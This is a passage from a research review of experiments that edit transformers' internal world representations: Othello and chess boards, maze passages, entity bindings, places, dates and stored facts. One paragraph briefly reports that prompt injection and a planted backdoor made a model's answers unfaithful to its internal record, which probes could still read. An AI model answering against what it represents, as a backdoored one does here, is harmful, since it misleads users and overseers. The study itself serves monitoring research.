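The evidence from Iago is harder to interpret. Its board directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to Classic's, but a rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for rotated random directions. A single rotation of the activations, applied in any of the first seven layers, also turned predictions for a Classic game into nearly perfect predictions for the corresponding Iago game. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model learned an abstract structure independent of the tokens. But a rotation might also relate two separate copies of the board, learned from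 games that differ only in their tokens. The edits that transfer directly between games are better evidence that the games share a representation.

### How the model selects a game

If the board record is mostly shared, something else must determine which game's moves to predict. Chawla and colleagues trained probes to estimate the probability of each game from the activations. In layers 1 to 4 (numbered from 1), the probes did no better than a baseline that used only the moves and their order. From layer 5 on, they were about 90% accurate.

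To find where this information comes from, the researchers measured how much higher the probe scored the correct game than the wrong one. The first three layers produced only a small margin. The layer-4 MLP amplified it about fivefold, and layer-5 attention then added the largest single increase.

They next set the output of each component to zero at the latest move and measured how far the layer-5 margin fell. It fell by 3.97 without the layer-4 MLP, by 1.58 without layer-5 attention, and by 1.16 without the layer-5 MLP. Attention consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Head 5 accounted for a fall of 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next strongest head. The path therefore runs from the layer-4 MLP through head 5 to the layer-5 MLP.

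The layer-4 MLP seems to compare the two games, Classic and NoMidFlip. Its output strongly distinguishes a tile's two possible states where the games disagree, and hardly at all elsewhere. The strength of this signal on each tile has a correlation of 0.975 with how often the games disagree there.

To test whether the path selects the game, Chawla and colleagues used one set of ambiguous move lists to find the direction in each component that separates Classic from NoMidFlip. They then added these directions while the model processed other ambiguous lists. Classic's share of the probability on moves legal in exactly one game was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Classic, and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering the second-strongest head in layer 5 with its own direction left the share unchanged.

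This is strong evidence that the path influences which game the model follows, because the model predicts different legal moves from the same move list depending on the edit. The control is also demanding, since it comes from the same layer and uses a direction fitted for the same purpose. Steering worked better toward NoMidFlip, where it nearly eliminated moves legal only in Classic, than toward Classic, where about a third of the probability stayed with NoMidFlip.

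It's less clear what the path switches. Classic and NoMidFlip have the same rule for legal moves and differ only in which discs flip, so the same pattern detectors could serve both. In an earlier test, adding a game direction at layer 5 made NoMidFlip moves more likely but barely changed how accurately a probe could read the NoMidFlip board, even on tiles where the two games' boards differ. Steering may therefore not work by rewriting those tiles. The model may instead keep information about both versions of them, with the path affecting which version the later layers use.

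An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the effect of ablating the path. Ablation reduced the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but it raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115, more than a hundredfold. Most positions don't require the model to distinguish between the games, so the damage appears mainly in the few that do.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) argues that researchers should look for several complementary mechanisms instead of one self-contained world model. The mixed Othello model fits that description because it uses the same board representation across games and a separate, much smaller mechanism to choose between them.

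### When one game becomes too unlikely

Classic and DelFlank diverge much faster. DelFlank allows so many moves that a random game soon includes one that Classic forbids. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. Longer move lists that are legal in both games are therefore out-of-distribution for DelFlank. If such a list occurs, it almost certainly comes from a Classic game, so the best prediction follows Classic's rules.

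The model evidently selects Classic early. On these lists, layer-5 probes recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, although the DelFlank probe is accurate on ordinary DelFlank games. Adding a DelFlank direction at layer 5, which had worked for NoMidFlip, had essentially no effect.

Adding it at layer 2 or 3 shifted the predictions towards DelFlank's legal moves, by about 75% of the maximum possible early in the game and about 30% by move 30. The edit also partly restored the DelFlank board, raising the layer-5 probe's accuracy from 67.1% to 77.4% when made at layer 2 and to 75.8% when made at layer 3.

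The model could apply DelFlank's rules to these move lists to some extent, but only if the edit came before it settled on Classic. An experimenter who had tried only layer 5 might have concluded that it couldn't apply them. The recovery was incomplete, especially late in the game, which suggests either that the edit was a poor substitute for the missing evidence or that the model never learned to track DelFlank boards well in such unusual positions.

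These results all come from one architecture trained on equal mixtures of two games, and Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once. The selection mechanism might well end up in a different head or layer in another training run.

### Detecting a broken rule

In the mixed model, a move that is legal in only one game reveals which game is under way, so the model has a reason to check it. The original Othello-GPT has no such reason, because every move in its training games is legal. Cao and colleagues nevertheless found that its activations differ after illegal moves. They distinguish three kinds:

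- a disc on an occupied tile;
- a disc on an empty tile where it traps nothing;
- a disc on a tile that would be legal only for the other player.

Linear probes were trained on the model's activations after its sixth layer, using legal games in which one move had been replaced with an illegal one. On new games, one probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves to occupied tiles, perhaps surprisingly, since that rule is the easiest to state.

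The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one position to the next:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

Here z_t is the list of 512 activations at move *t*. The detector compares each distance with what is normal at that stage of a legal game, then uses the four steps before move *t* and the four after to check whether the steps become unusually short from that move onward. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time. This rate was 76% for illegal moves that trap no pieces and 60% for moves onto occupied tiles. Measuring the steps in sparse autoencoder features raised the overall rate to about 75%.

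An illegal move flips no discs, which might explain the shorter steps but would not explain why the detector does worse on occupied tiles. Because illegal moves are rare in the model's own play, the detector would raise far too many false alarms in practice. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal positions.

The model's own rare errors would make a more relevant test set. When Cao and colleagues let the model play 1,000 games against itself, 885 were legal throughout. The detection scores come from illegal moves that the researchers inserted, which may differ from the model's own mistakes in ways that make them easier to detect. A detector could work well on the inserted moves but miss illegal moves that the model wrongly treats as legal.

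Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the model uses the difference between legal and illegal moves. They propose pushing the activations in the direction of each kind of illegal move. If the model's predictions depend on these directions, pushing towards "occupied tile" should make moves onto occupied tiles more likely and leave the likelihood of the other two kinds of illegal move largely unchanged.

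## Edits in chess and maze models

Most of the Othello results come from models trained on random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, notes that the same editing methods had given poor results on a model trained on games between people. He suspected a lack of data, since that model had seen only 132,921 games, so he trained two transformers on 16 million games from the chess site Lichess.

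The two models read a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. About 99.6% of the 8-layer model's moves are legal, compared with 99.8% for the 16-layer model.

### Removing a chess piece

A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece, labeled "mine" or "theirs". It classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network of the same size.

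For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2. He subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, left the text of the game unchanged, and sampled five moves. The table shows how many of the larger model's moves were legal.

| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
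| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% is less informative than the fall on the real board. The unedited model mostly failed by moving the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged moving that piece would also score well. The fall happens because the edited model moves other pieces onto the square it now treats as empty. The two rates imply that at least 6.6% of the edited model's moves were legal *only* on the altered board, compared with at most 0.1% before the edit. These moves correspond to the newly legal move in the Othello experiments.

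The edit also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct, which may explain some of the remaining errors. When Karvonen searched for an edit strength that worked in each position, the success rate rose to about 98%. That is an upper bound, because Karvonen chose each strength by checking whether the edit worked. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should shrink exponentially as the game gets longer, so a single fixed strength probably works poorly in some positions.

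In the smaller chess model, editing only the fifth of eight layers gave 85.5% legal moves, close to the 90.4% from the best edit of several layers. Single-layer edits had been much weaker in Othello-GPT. Editing only the last layer of the chess model gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without an edit. Late edits had also failed in Othello-GPT.

Researchers disagree about whether chess models use their internal boards at all. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them the board read by a probe has no causal role in predicting moves. They compared the change in activations that would improve the probe's reading with the change that would improve the model's next prediction, and found that the two directions were almost at right angles. But their probes read only the last layer, where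 Karvonen's edit also had almost no effect. A model could use its board in the middle layers to work out the legal moves and still have an unused copy in the last layer.

### Raising and lowering skill

A model can predict a human player's moves better if it estimates how strong the player is. A second probe classified whether the white player's Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

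Karvonen built a steering vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added or subtracted it throughout play to change the estimate. The opponent was the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, roughly 1300 Elo. Each score below covers 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
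| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Karvonen made sure that over 98% of moves stayed legal after these edits. The larger model can go from winning most of its games to losing nearly all of them while still playing mostly legal moves, which suggests that it computes whether a move is legal at least partly separately from how good it is.

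Davis and colleagues report that the residual stream of their chess model depends on the current board and not on how the game reached it. That can't be strictly true of Karvonen's models, because they also estimate player skill, and two players of different strength can reach the same board.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) tests a model at different skill levels (Elo ratings) by removing each attention head in turn and measuring how much the score of a knight fork changes (a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once). At higher Elo, the heads that affected the score were deeper in the network on average. A higher skill level therefore seems to change how the model computes the move, not just how reliably it picks the best one at the end.

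### Missing rules or an inferred weak player

When games began with 20 random moves, the larger model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen attributes the drop to the model predicting more weak moves because the opening looks like a game between very weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, although it could assign only two labels and had not been trained on random games.

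The skill edit is stronger evidence. It recovered half of the larger model's lost score and nearly half of the smaller one's. Adding one fixed vector can hardly teach a model rules it lacks, so the models must already have had that much ability. Half may be an underestimate, because random moves often leave one side with a large advantage. This should pull any player's score towards 50%, so a model that recovered all its skill might still score below 69.6%.

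A model's inference that a player is weak explains bad moves but not illegal ones, because Lichess doesn't accept illegal moves from anyone. Balogh and Jelasity measured illegal moves directly. One of their models, also trained on 16 million Lichess games, played black from 1,000 openings of each kind. The table shows how many games ended with an illegal move by the model.

| How white's moves were chosen | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
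|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own favourite legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| To provoke an illegal reply | about 38.5% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

After 20 random moves, the number Karvonen used, the model made fewer illegal moves than usual when it also chose white's moves, but many more against the other two opponents. After 60 random moves, the rate was higher than usual against all three opponents. The model's grasp of the rules therefore weakens in strange positions, though 20 random moves followed by ordinary play may not be enough to show it.

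The two explanations might still be connected. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that models trained on good games seem reliable because they give most of their probability to a few strong moves. If a random opening leads the model to predict a weak player's moves, the model may spread its probability over more moves, including illegal ones. Adding Karvonen's skill vector in this experiment would show whether the illegal moves become rarer.

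In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best move in over 500 million positions, so it had no weak player to imitate. The model receives the current board, with no list of moves. They then tested it on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order.

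The model still played worse in Chess960 than in standard chess, finishing fifth rather than third of six in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Its moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% over whole Chess960 games, and 96.45% on the shuffled starting positions themselves. Unfamiliar positions can therefore weaken play without the model inferring anything about skill, and they weaken its strategy before they affect the legality of its moves. Against people and programs on Lichess, however, its ratings were about the same in both games (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also rely on familiar openings.

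On much stranger boards, with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of the model's moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's top move. The researchers also tested 1,000 puzzles with combinations of pieces that they had removed from the training data, such as three white queens. The model made only four illegal moves, all attempts to move a *pinned* piece, one that has to stay put because it shields the king. Applying that rule requires checking a whole line of pieces as well as knowing how the pinned piece moves.

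### Editing an attack in a stronger chess model

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) edited relations between pieces in Leela Chess Zero, which reaches grandmaster strength even without searching ahead. In one position they studied in detail, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the model gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gives a pawn capture.

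One of the model's features marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7, next to h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. The drop is appropriate because a rook defending h7 could capture the queen.

A second edit switched off the feature for White's pawn on g2, which raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%. Deleting that pawn from the input raised it to 91.7%. The close agreement is a good check on the edit, because the changed input shows what the model does when the pawn really is missing.

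The reason the pawn matters so much is less clear. Lin and colleagues argue that it makes the model overestimate the need for defence, partly through a feature related to exchanging queens. But directly reducing that feature added only 3.6 percentage points to the probability of checkmate, so most of the pawn's effect must come through something else.

### Opening and closing passages in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to solve small mazes written as text. The input lists each pair of connected neighbouring cells, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target. The model has to write out the path between them. The training mazes have no loops, so each has only one correct solution. The two models they studied, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

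Some attention heads in the first layer move information about the two cells to the semicolon that follows them, and the model stores the passage there. Spies and colleagues separated these records into features with a sparse autoencoder. Terry has one feature for each passage, while Stan combines a feature specific to the passage with one shared by all passages. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models with linear probes failed, because editing along the probe's direction would also alter the shared feature. In chess, however, Davis and colleagues had found that linear probes worked far better than sparse autoencoders.

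The researchers tried to open a passage by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed for it, and to close one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model's path fit the altered maze. Opening passages worked better than closing them. In Stan, 35% of openings succeeded and every closing failed.

The tests of closing passages, however, started from mazes with one more passage than Stan had seen in training. Stan could not solve mazes that long even before the edit, so its failures there are not evidence about closing passages. Terry can handle longer inputs, so its results are better evidence of an asymmetry between opening and closing passages. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a passage exists than on the absence of those signs.

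But the two edits also differed in size. An opened passage has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers switched its feature on at every semicolon, up to about 35 in a six-by-six maze. Closing a passage effectively changed only one. The input also still listed the closed passage, so later layers could have read it there. Opening a passage didn't contradict the input, which never lists walls. Switching the feature on at a single semicolon would make the comparison fairer.

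Stan's successful openings show that an internal edit can work where the same change to the input fails. Writing an extra passage into the text makes the input longer than any in training, and Stan learned a separate vector for each text position. Switching on the feature adds the passage without lengthening the text. Stan's failure on longer mazes is therefore at least partly due to input length, not an inability to use another passage.

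### Editing a plan

Edits can also change what a model is going to do. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. For each square, linear probes read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions form a plan, and the researchers could steer the player by altering it.

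*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how such a network represents and extends its plan. It also notes that giving the network more time to compute, by showing it the first position ten times, improves its solve rate by 4.7%.

Steering shows that the network uses its plan, but not whether it has learned a rule about the world. An experimenter could test for a rule by editing the plan to include a route through a wall and checking whether the network corrects it.

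### Constraints that held and edits that worked one way

When an edit removed a piece from a chess model's internal representation of the board, the model could move other pieces onto that square. Most moves stayed legal even when an edit greatly changed the quality of play. Leela favored a queen's attack much less when an edit made the target square seem defended. The maze models could plot a path through a passage that existed only in their activations.

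Karvonen only removed pieces, so his experiment doesn't show whether a chess model would give an inserted piece its proper moves. His skill edits could both raise and lower the model's skill after random openings. From the normal start they mostly lowered it. The larger model lost 58 points with the downward edit and gained only 3 with the upward one. He attributes this to the training games, whose players averaged 1690 Elo, which is better than the model can play. The best downward edit also covered layers 1 to 15, while the best upward edit covered only layers 11 to 15. In the mazes, opening passages worked better than closing them, but only Terry's results are evidence for that difference.

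## Editing places, objects and facts in language models

After an experimenter removes a pawn from a chess model's record of the board, a short program can list every legal move. No comparable program can list every acceptable continuation of ordinary text. Suppose a story puts a key and an apple in a chest, and the experimenter changes a language model's internal record so that the key is no longer there. The next sentence could be about almost anything. It may well have someone take the apple out of the chest, but it shouldn't have someone take the key out.

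Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used an idea from linguistics to state such implications. A text is compatible with a set of possible situations, and each new sentence narrows or changes that set. A proposition is true if it holds in all the remaining situations, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. If the key was the only thing in the chest, "You pick up the key" makes it true that the chest is empty, even though it doesn't mention the chest. An experimenter can then require that the model's continuation not rely on anything false.

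Some edits don't determine what else should change. If an experimenter replaces "Texas" with "California" in a model's internal representation while the prompt still mentions Dallas, the edit could mean that Dallas is in California or that the question is about another city. The experimenter has to decide in advance what the edit implies, and most studies check only one or two implications.

### Emptying a beaker

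Li and colleagues tested BART and T5, two language models that each have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the text into one vector per token, and the decoder generates a continuation from those vectors. They fine-tuned both models on Alchemy, a collection of instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids. Each text begins by listing what every beaker contains, and the models learned to generate the next instruction.

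A linear probe of T5 gave the correct final contents for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of texts. The probes worked best on the vectors for a beaker's own description at the start of the text, so the experimenters edited those vectors.

They wrote two texts with the same starting contents. One ended by draining the first beaker completely, and the other by draining the second. In the encoder's output for the first text, they then replaced the vectors describing the second beaker with the corresponding vectors from the other text. The combination should describe two empty beakers, although neither text did. The decoder's next instruction should therefore not drain, pour from or mix either one. The table shows how often the instructions satisfied each constraint.

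| Vectors given to the decoder | BART: first beaker empty | BART: second beaker empty | BART: both empty | T5: first beaker empty | T5: second beaker empty | T5: both empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First beaker drained | 96.2% | 21.6% | 20.4% | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Second beaker drained | 24.1% | 87.7% | 16.1% | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Combination | 86.7% | 64.8% | 57.7% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

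In T5, the edit worked nearly as well as describing the change in the text. T5 avoided the second beaker 84.5% of the time after the edit and 87.2% of the time when the text described draining that beaker. In BART, the edit was clearly less effective than the text, at 64.8% compared with 87.7%.

These results suggest that the models learned a modest constraint, that nobody can use liquid from an empty beaker. But the copied vectors might encode "just drained" instead of "empty", and the models might have learned that instructions seldom mention a beaker again just after it is drained. Draining a beaker and then refilling it would separate the two explanations. The edited state is also possible under the rules, since a text could drain both beakers. The experiment therefore tests whether the decoder uses the copied information, but not how it handles a state that the rules exclude.

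*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a 2022 thesis, used the same Alchemy texts but gave the language model access to the true contents of the beakers during training. This significantly improved its predictions of both the contents and the text. The improvement suggests that a model trained on text alone has an incomplete record of the contents or doesn't fully use it, since otherwise the extra information should have added little.

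### Which person goes with which country

When a text mentions several people and several places, a model must also keep track of which person goes with which place. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that say which country's capital each person lives in. For example, a prompt might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in.

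They proposed that the model marks the two members of each pair with a shared tag, which they call a *binding ID*. If the tags are vectors that the model simply adds, then the activations for pair number *k* are

activations at the name = (vector for the name) + (name tag *k*)

activations at the country = (vector for the country) + (country tag *k*)

Subtracting the average activations for first-mentioned countries from those for second-mentioned ones, over many prompts, cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags without changing the countries. The same can be done with the names.

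The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, measured against the original text. Each control adds and subtracts a random vector of the same length.

| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person | Random vectors, first person | Random vectors, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
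| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping either set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. If the swaps had merely damaged the model, they would not have cancelled out. The answers also require a small inference, because the edit changes which country is paired with Bob but the answer is a city. The model has to combine the altered pairing with the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

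Tags from other tasks often worked too. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in prompts with three pairs, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruits, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and only 0.47 with tags from short biographies. The rule behind these results is that a property belongs to the thing that shares its tag. This rule concerns how descriptions work, not which people can live in which countries.

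The tags may partly record order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction that encodes whether an item came first, second or third in the text, and shifting activations along it made models assign a different property to an entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) replaced activations in Gemma-2-2B with activations from other runs of the same task, and found that order alone did not predict the model's answers, which required a combination of three mechanisms. Feng and Steinhardt had also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method of binding. An edit to one mechanism could therefore fail because another still carries the original pairing, much as earlier moves can restore a disc in Othello-GPT.

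Even if a model records the facts in a text correctly, its answer may still be wrong. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that read whole statements from a model, such as "Greg works as a nurse". They trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked when the same information appeared in short stories or in Spanish. In three settings where the model's answers were unfaithful to the text (prompt injection, a planted backdoor and gender bias), the decoded statements remained faithful. These probes only read the record, but if a model can store one thing and answer another, an edit may change the record correctly without changing the answer.

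### Relations that the text never states

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of implications in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. They gave models two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relations that follow from them. They tested 11 models, ranging from about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on 14 kinds of relation, including family relations, age comparisons and interactions between biological molecules. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

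The researchers then combined activations from different prompts. In one experiment, they replaced the activations for the first "Beth" in the sentence above with those for "Eve" from "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". The model then named Alice as Eve's mother, and answered as if Carol were Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. If the activations for Eve had carried the information "her mother is Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother.

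Changing one word of the text would have had a smaller effect. The second "Beth" was still in place, so the text would have read "Alice has daughter Eve; Beth has daughter Carol", which doesn't connect Eve with Carol. The edited activations evidently gave Eve the middle role in the whole family, not just in the first sentence.

Names and roles also added together, as in the binding experiments. Qin and colleagues gave the same name a different role in each of two prompts and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, which left the difference between the roles. When they added this difference to one person's activations in a new family and subtracted it from another's, the models mostly answered as if those two people had swapped places.

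For any edit, it matters when the model works out the unstated relations. It might do so while reading and store the result that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, or it might store only the two stated links and combine them when someone asks. To find out, the researchers used a second prompt that differed only in the first relation, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the second statement from this prompt into the original one. If those activations already contained Carol's relation to Alice, the model should have answered as if the two were sisters.

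The model's answers generally matched the original family, in which Carol is the granddaughter. So models seem to store mainly the stated links and combine them when needed. This would explain why conclusions update so well after edits to described situations, since the model computes any conclusion that depends on an altered link after the edit. There were exceptions, most visibly in family trees, where some answers shifted towards the second prompt. In those cases, the model had apparently worked out part of the relation in advance, so an experimenter would have to find and change that part too.

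*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-70B on descriptions of objects that move between seven boxes. The probes found no consistent encoding of all the boxes' contents in the final token's vector. Othello-GPT keeps the whole board in one such vector, so an experimenter can edit it there. A language model may instead spread the situation over the tokens that mention each object, which would leave no single place to edit it. The probes may also have missed an encoding that exists.

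### Places and dates

Language models also learn about real places and events in training. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of people, works and news headlines, from a model's activations at their names. The probe on the largest Llama-2 model reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

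Most of the evidence for these maps comes from reading activations, not changing them. Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a probe could produce a good map from a model that stores no coordinates. If the model has a separate feature for each country, the probe can learn where the countries are and put every city at the centre of its country, so the geography would come from the probe.

To check whether the model itself had learned spatial features, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to the tested place's true location than its own predicted location is, so chance is 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the error for the largest model from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not in the right location.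 Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features, and note that features for larger regions could still explain the result.

Their interventions are much smaller. In Llama-2-7B, they found one neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19", fixed the neuron at different values, and recorded which digit the model predicted next. Changing the neuron's value was enough to change the predicted decade in all three examples: one song, one film and one book. They also compared this neuron with nine others in the same layer.

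The experiment shows that the neuron can influence a date, but it tested only the digit, so it doesn't show that the model adjusts anything that depends on the date. If an edit changes a novel's date from the 1960s to the 1920s, a model that has learned how dates work should also change its answers about whether the author could have owned a television or which war had just ended.

Setting single neurons to zero gave some indirect evidence of wider effects. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for the Wikipedia passages where this most harmed the model's predictions. For one "space neuron", the affected word was often "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss there rose by 1.97, which in the usual units means the correct word's probability fell to about a seventh of its previous value. For another space neuron, all ten of the worst-affected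 passages were about climate, such as the classification of a tropical savanna.

Climate depends on location, so a model might well use a place's position to predict its climate. But the neuron might equally respond to tropical places or to mentions of weather. These passages are also the ten most extreme from a large collection, so they may not be typical. The results for the two "time neurons" are even harder to interpret because many of the affected words were album titles.

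Researchers can also test a model's internal map by changing where it represents a city. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers moved a model's activations for a city towards or away from the activations that a probe associated with its true coordinates. Moving them away made the model significantly worse at naming the country. The paper objects that true answers are the wrong standard of success, because the models had learned to predict text, and that the researchers tested only directions that corresponded to real geography.

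Worse answers after an intervention show that the direction matters, but they don't show that the model uses it as a map. To test that, researchers would have to change the model's internal coordinates for Tokyo to those of Lyon and see whether the model then places Tokyo in France.

### Moving objects in a described scene

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tried to edit where objects are. They gave the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table". After reducing the activations to a few dimensions, they found that opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions, and that adding the directions for "above" and "right" gave a result close to the direction for "diagonally above and right".

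They then added one of these directions to the activations at the last token before the model's answer and asked where the object was. For "above", "below" and "left", the model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials. It did so 79 times for "right", 62 times for "in front" and only 5 times for "behind". The overall success rate was 74.3%.

Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several words long, but that would not directly explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. "In front" and "behind" were also poorly aligned as opposites in the full activations, and became nearly perfect opposites only after the reduction to a few dimensions. The direction used for steering may therefore have missed much of what the model uses for depth.

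Even the perfect scores don't show whether the edit changed the cup's position in the model's record. Adding a direction for "left" at the last moment may simply make the word "left" more likely. If the cup is now to the left of the table in that record, the table must be to the right of the cup, and a book to the left of the cup must also be to the left of the table. Asking about the table or the book would test these consequences, but Tehenan and colleagues asked only about the direction they had added.

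*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) comes closer to testing consequences. In one of its tasks, the model follows a series of movement instructions, so each position depends on the one before. When the researchers replaced activations in the middle of the network with those from a different spatial state, the outputs shifted towards the path that would follow from that state. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers. This pattern suggests that the later layers still had to compute something from the altered position, because a change that directly favoured certain output words should work well near the output.

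The researchers also removed the most important spatial features they had found with a sparse autoencoder. Accuracy fell by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on following movements, while removing unrelated features had a negligible effect. These results support the claim that the features matter, though a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show which path the model would have followed instead.

### Replacing Texas with California

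A model can also use facts from training as intermediate steps in working out an answer. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it could first identify the state and then its capital. It could also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both methods give the same answer, so the output doesn't show which one the model used.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that features for Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

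The edit supplied a different state, and the rest of the network applied the same state-to-capital relation to it as it would have to Texas. The model satisfied the constraint that the capital must belong to the state, even though the prompt gave no reason to consider that state. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced this result.

"Dallas" was still in the prompt, but it did not restore the original answer. The edit was more successful in this respect than single-layer edits in Othello-GPT, where later layers brought back the old disc. The short calculation may have helped, since the model needs the state only once, to find the capital. The experiment tested only the capital, so it doesn't show whether the same edit would change the answer to a question about the state's governor or coastline, or whether the model would then place Dallas in California.

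### Changing a fact in the weights

An edit to activations lasts for one run, so the next time someone asks about Dallas, the model computes "Texas" again. To change a fact for every later run, an experimenter has to change the weights.

This difference matches where the information comes from. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model has to hold a pairing introduced in the prompt, such as Alice and France, in its activations, while it stores facts learned in training in its weights. According to earlier work that Gurnee and Tegmark summarise, the multi-layer perceptrons in the early and middle layers supply these learned facts, usually at the last token of the subject's name.

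In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues edited facts in a language model with a method called ROME, which makes the same kind of rank-one change that put trees on church towers in an image generator. The key is now the pattern of activations for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and ROME chooses the new value so that the model names a different city as the tower's location.

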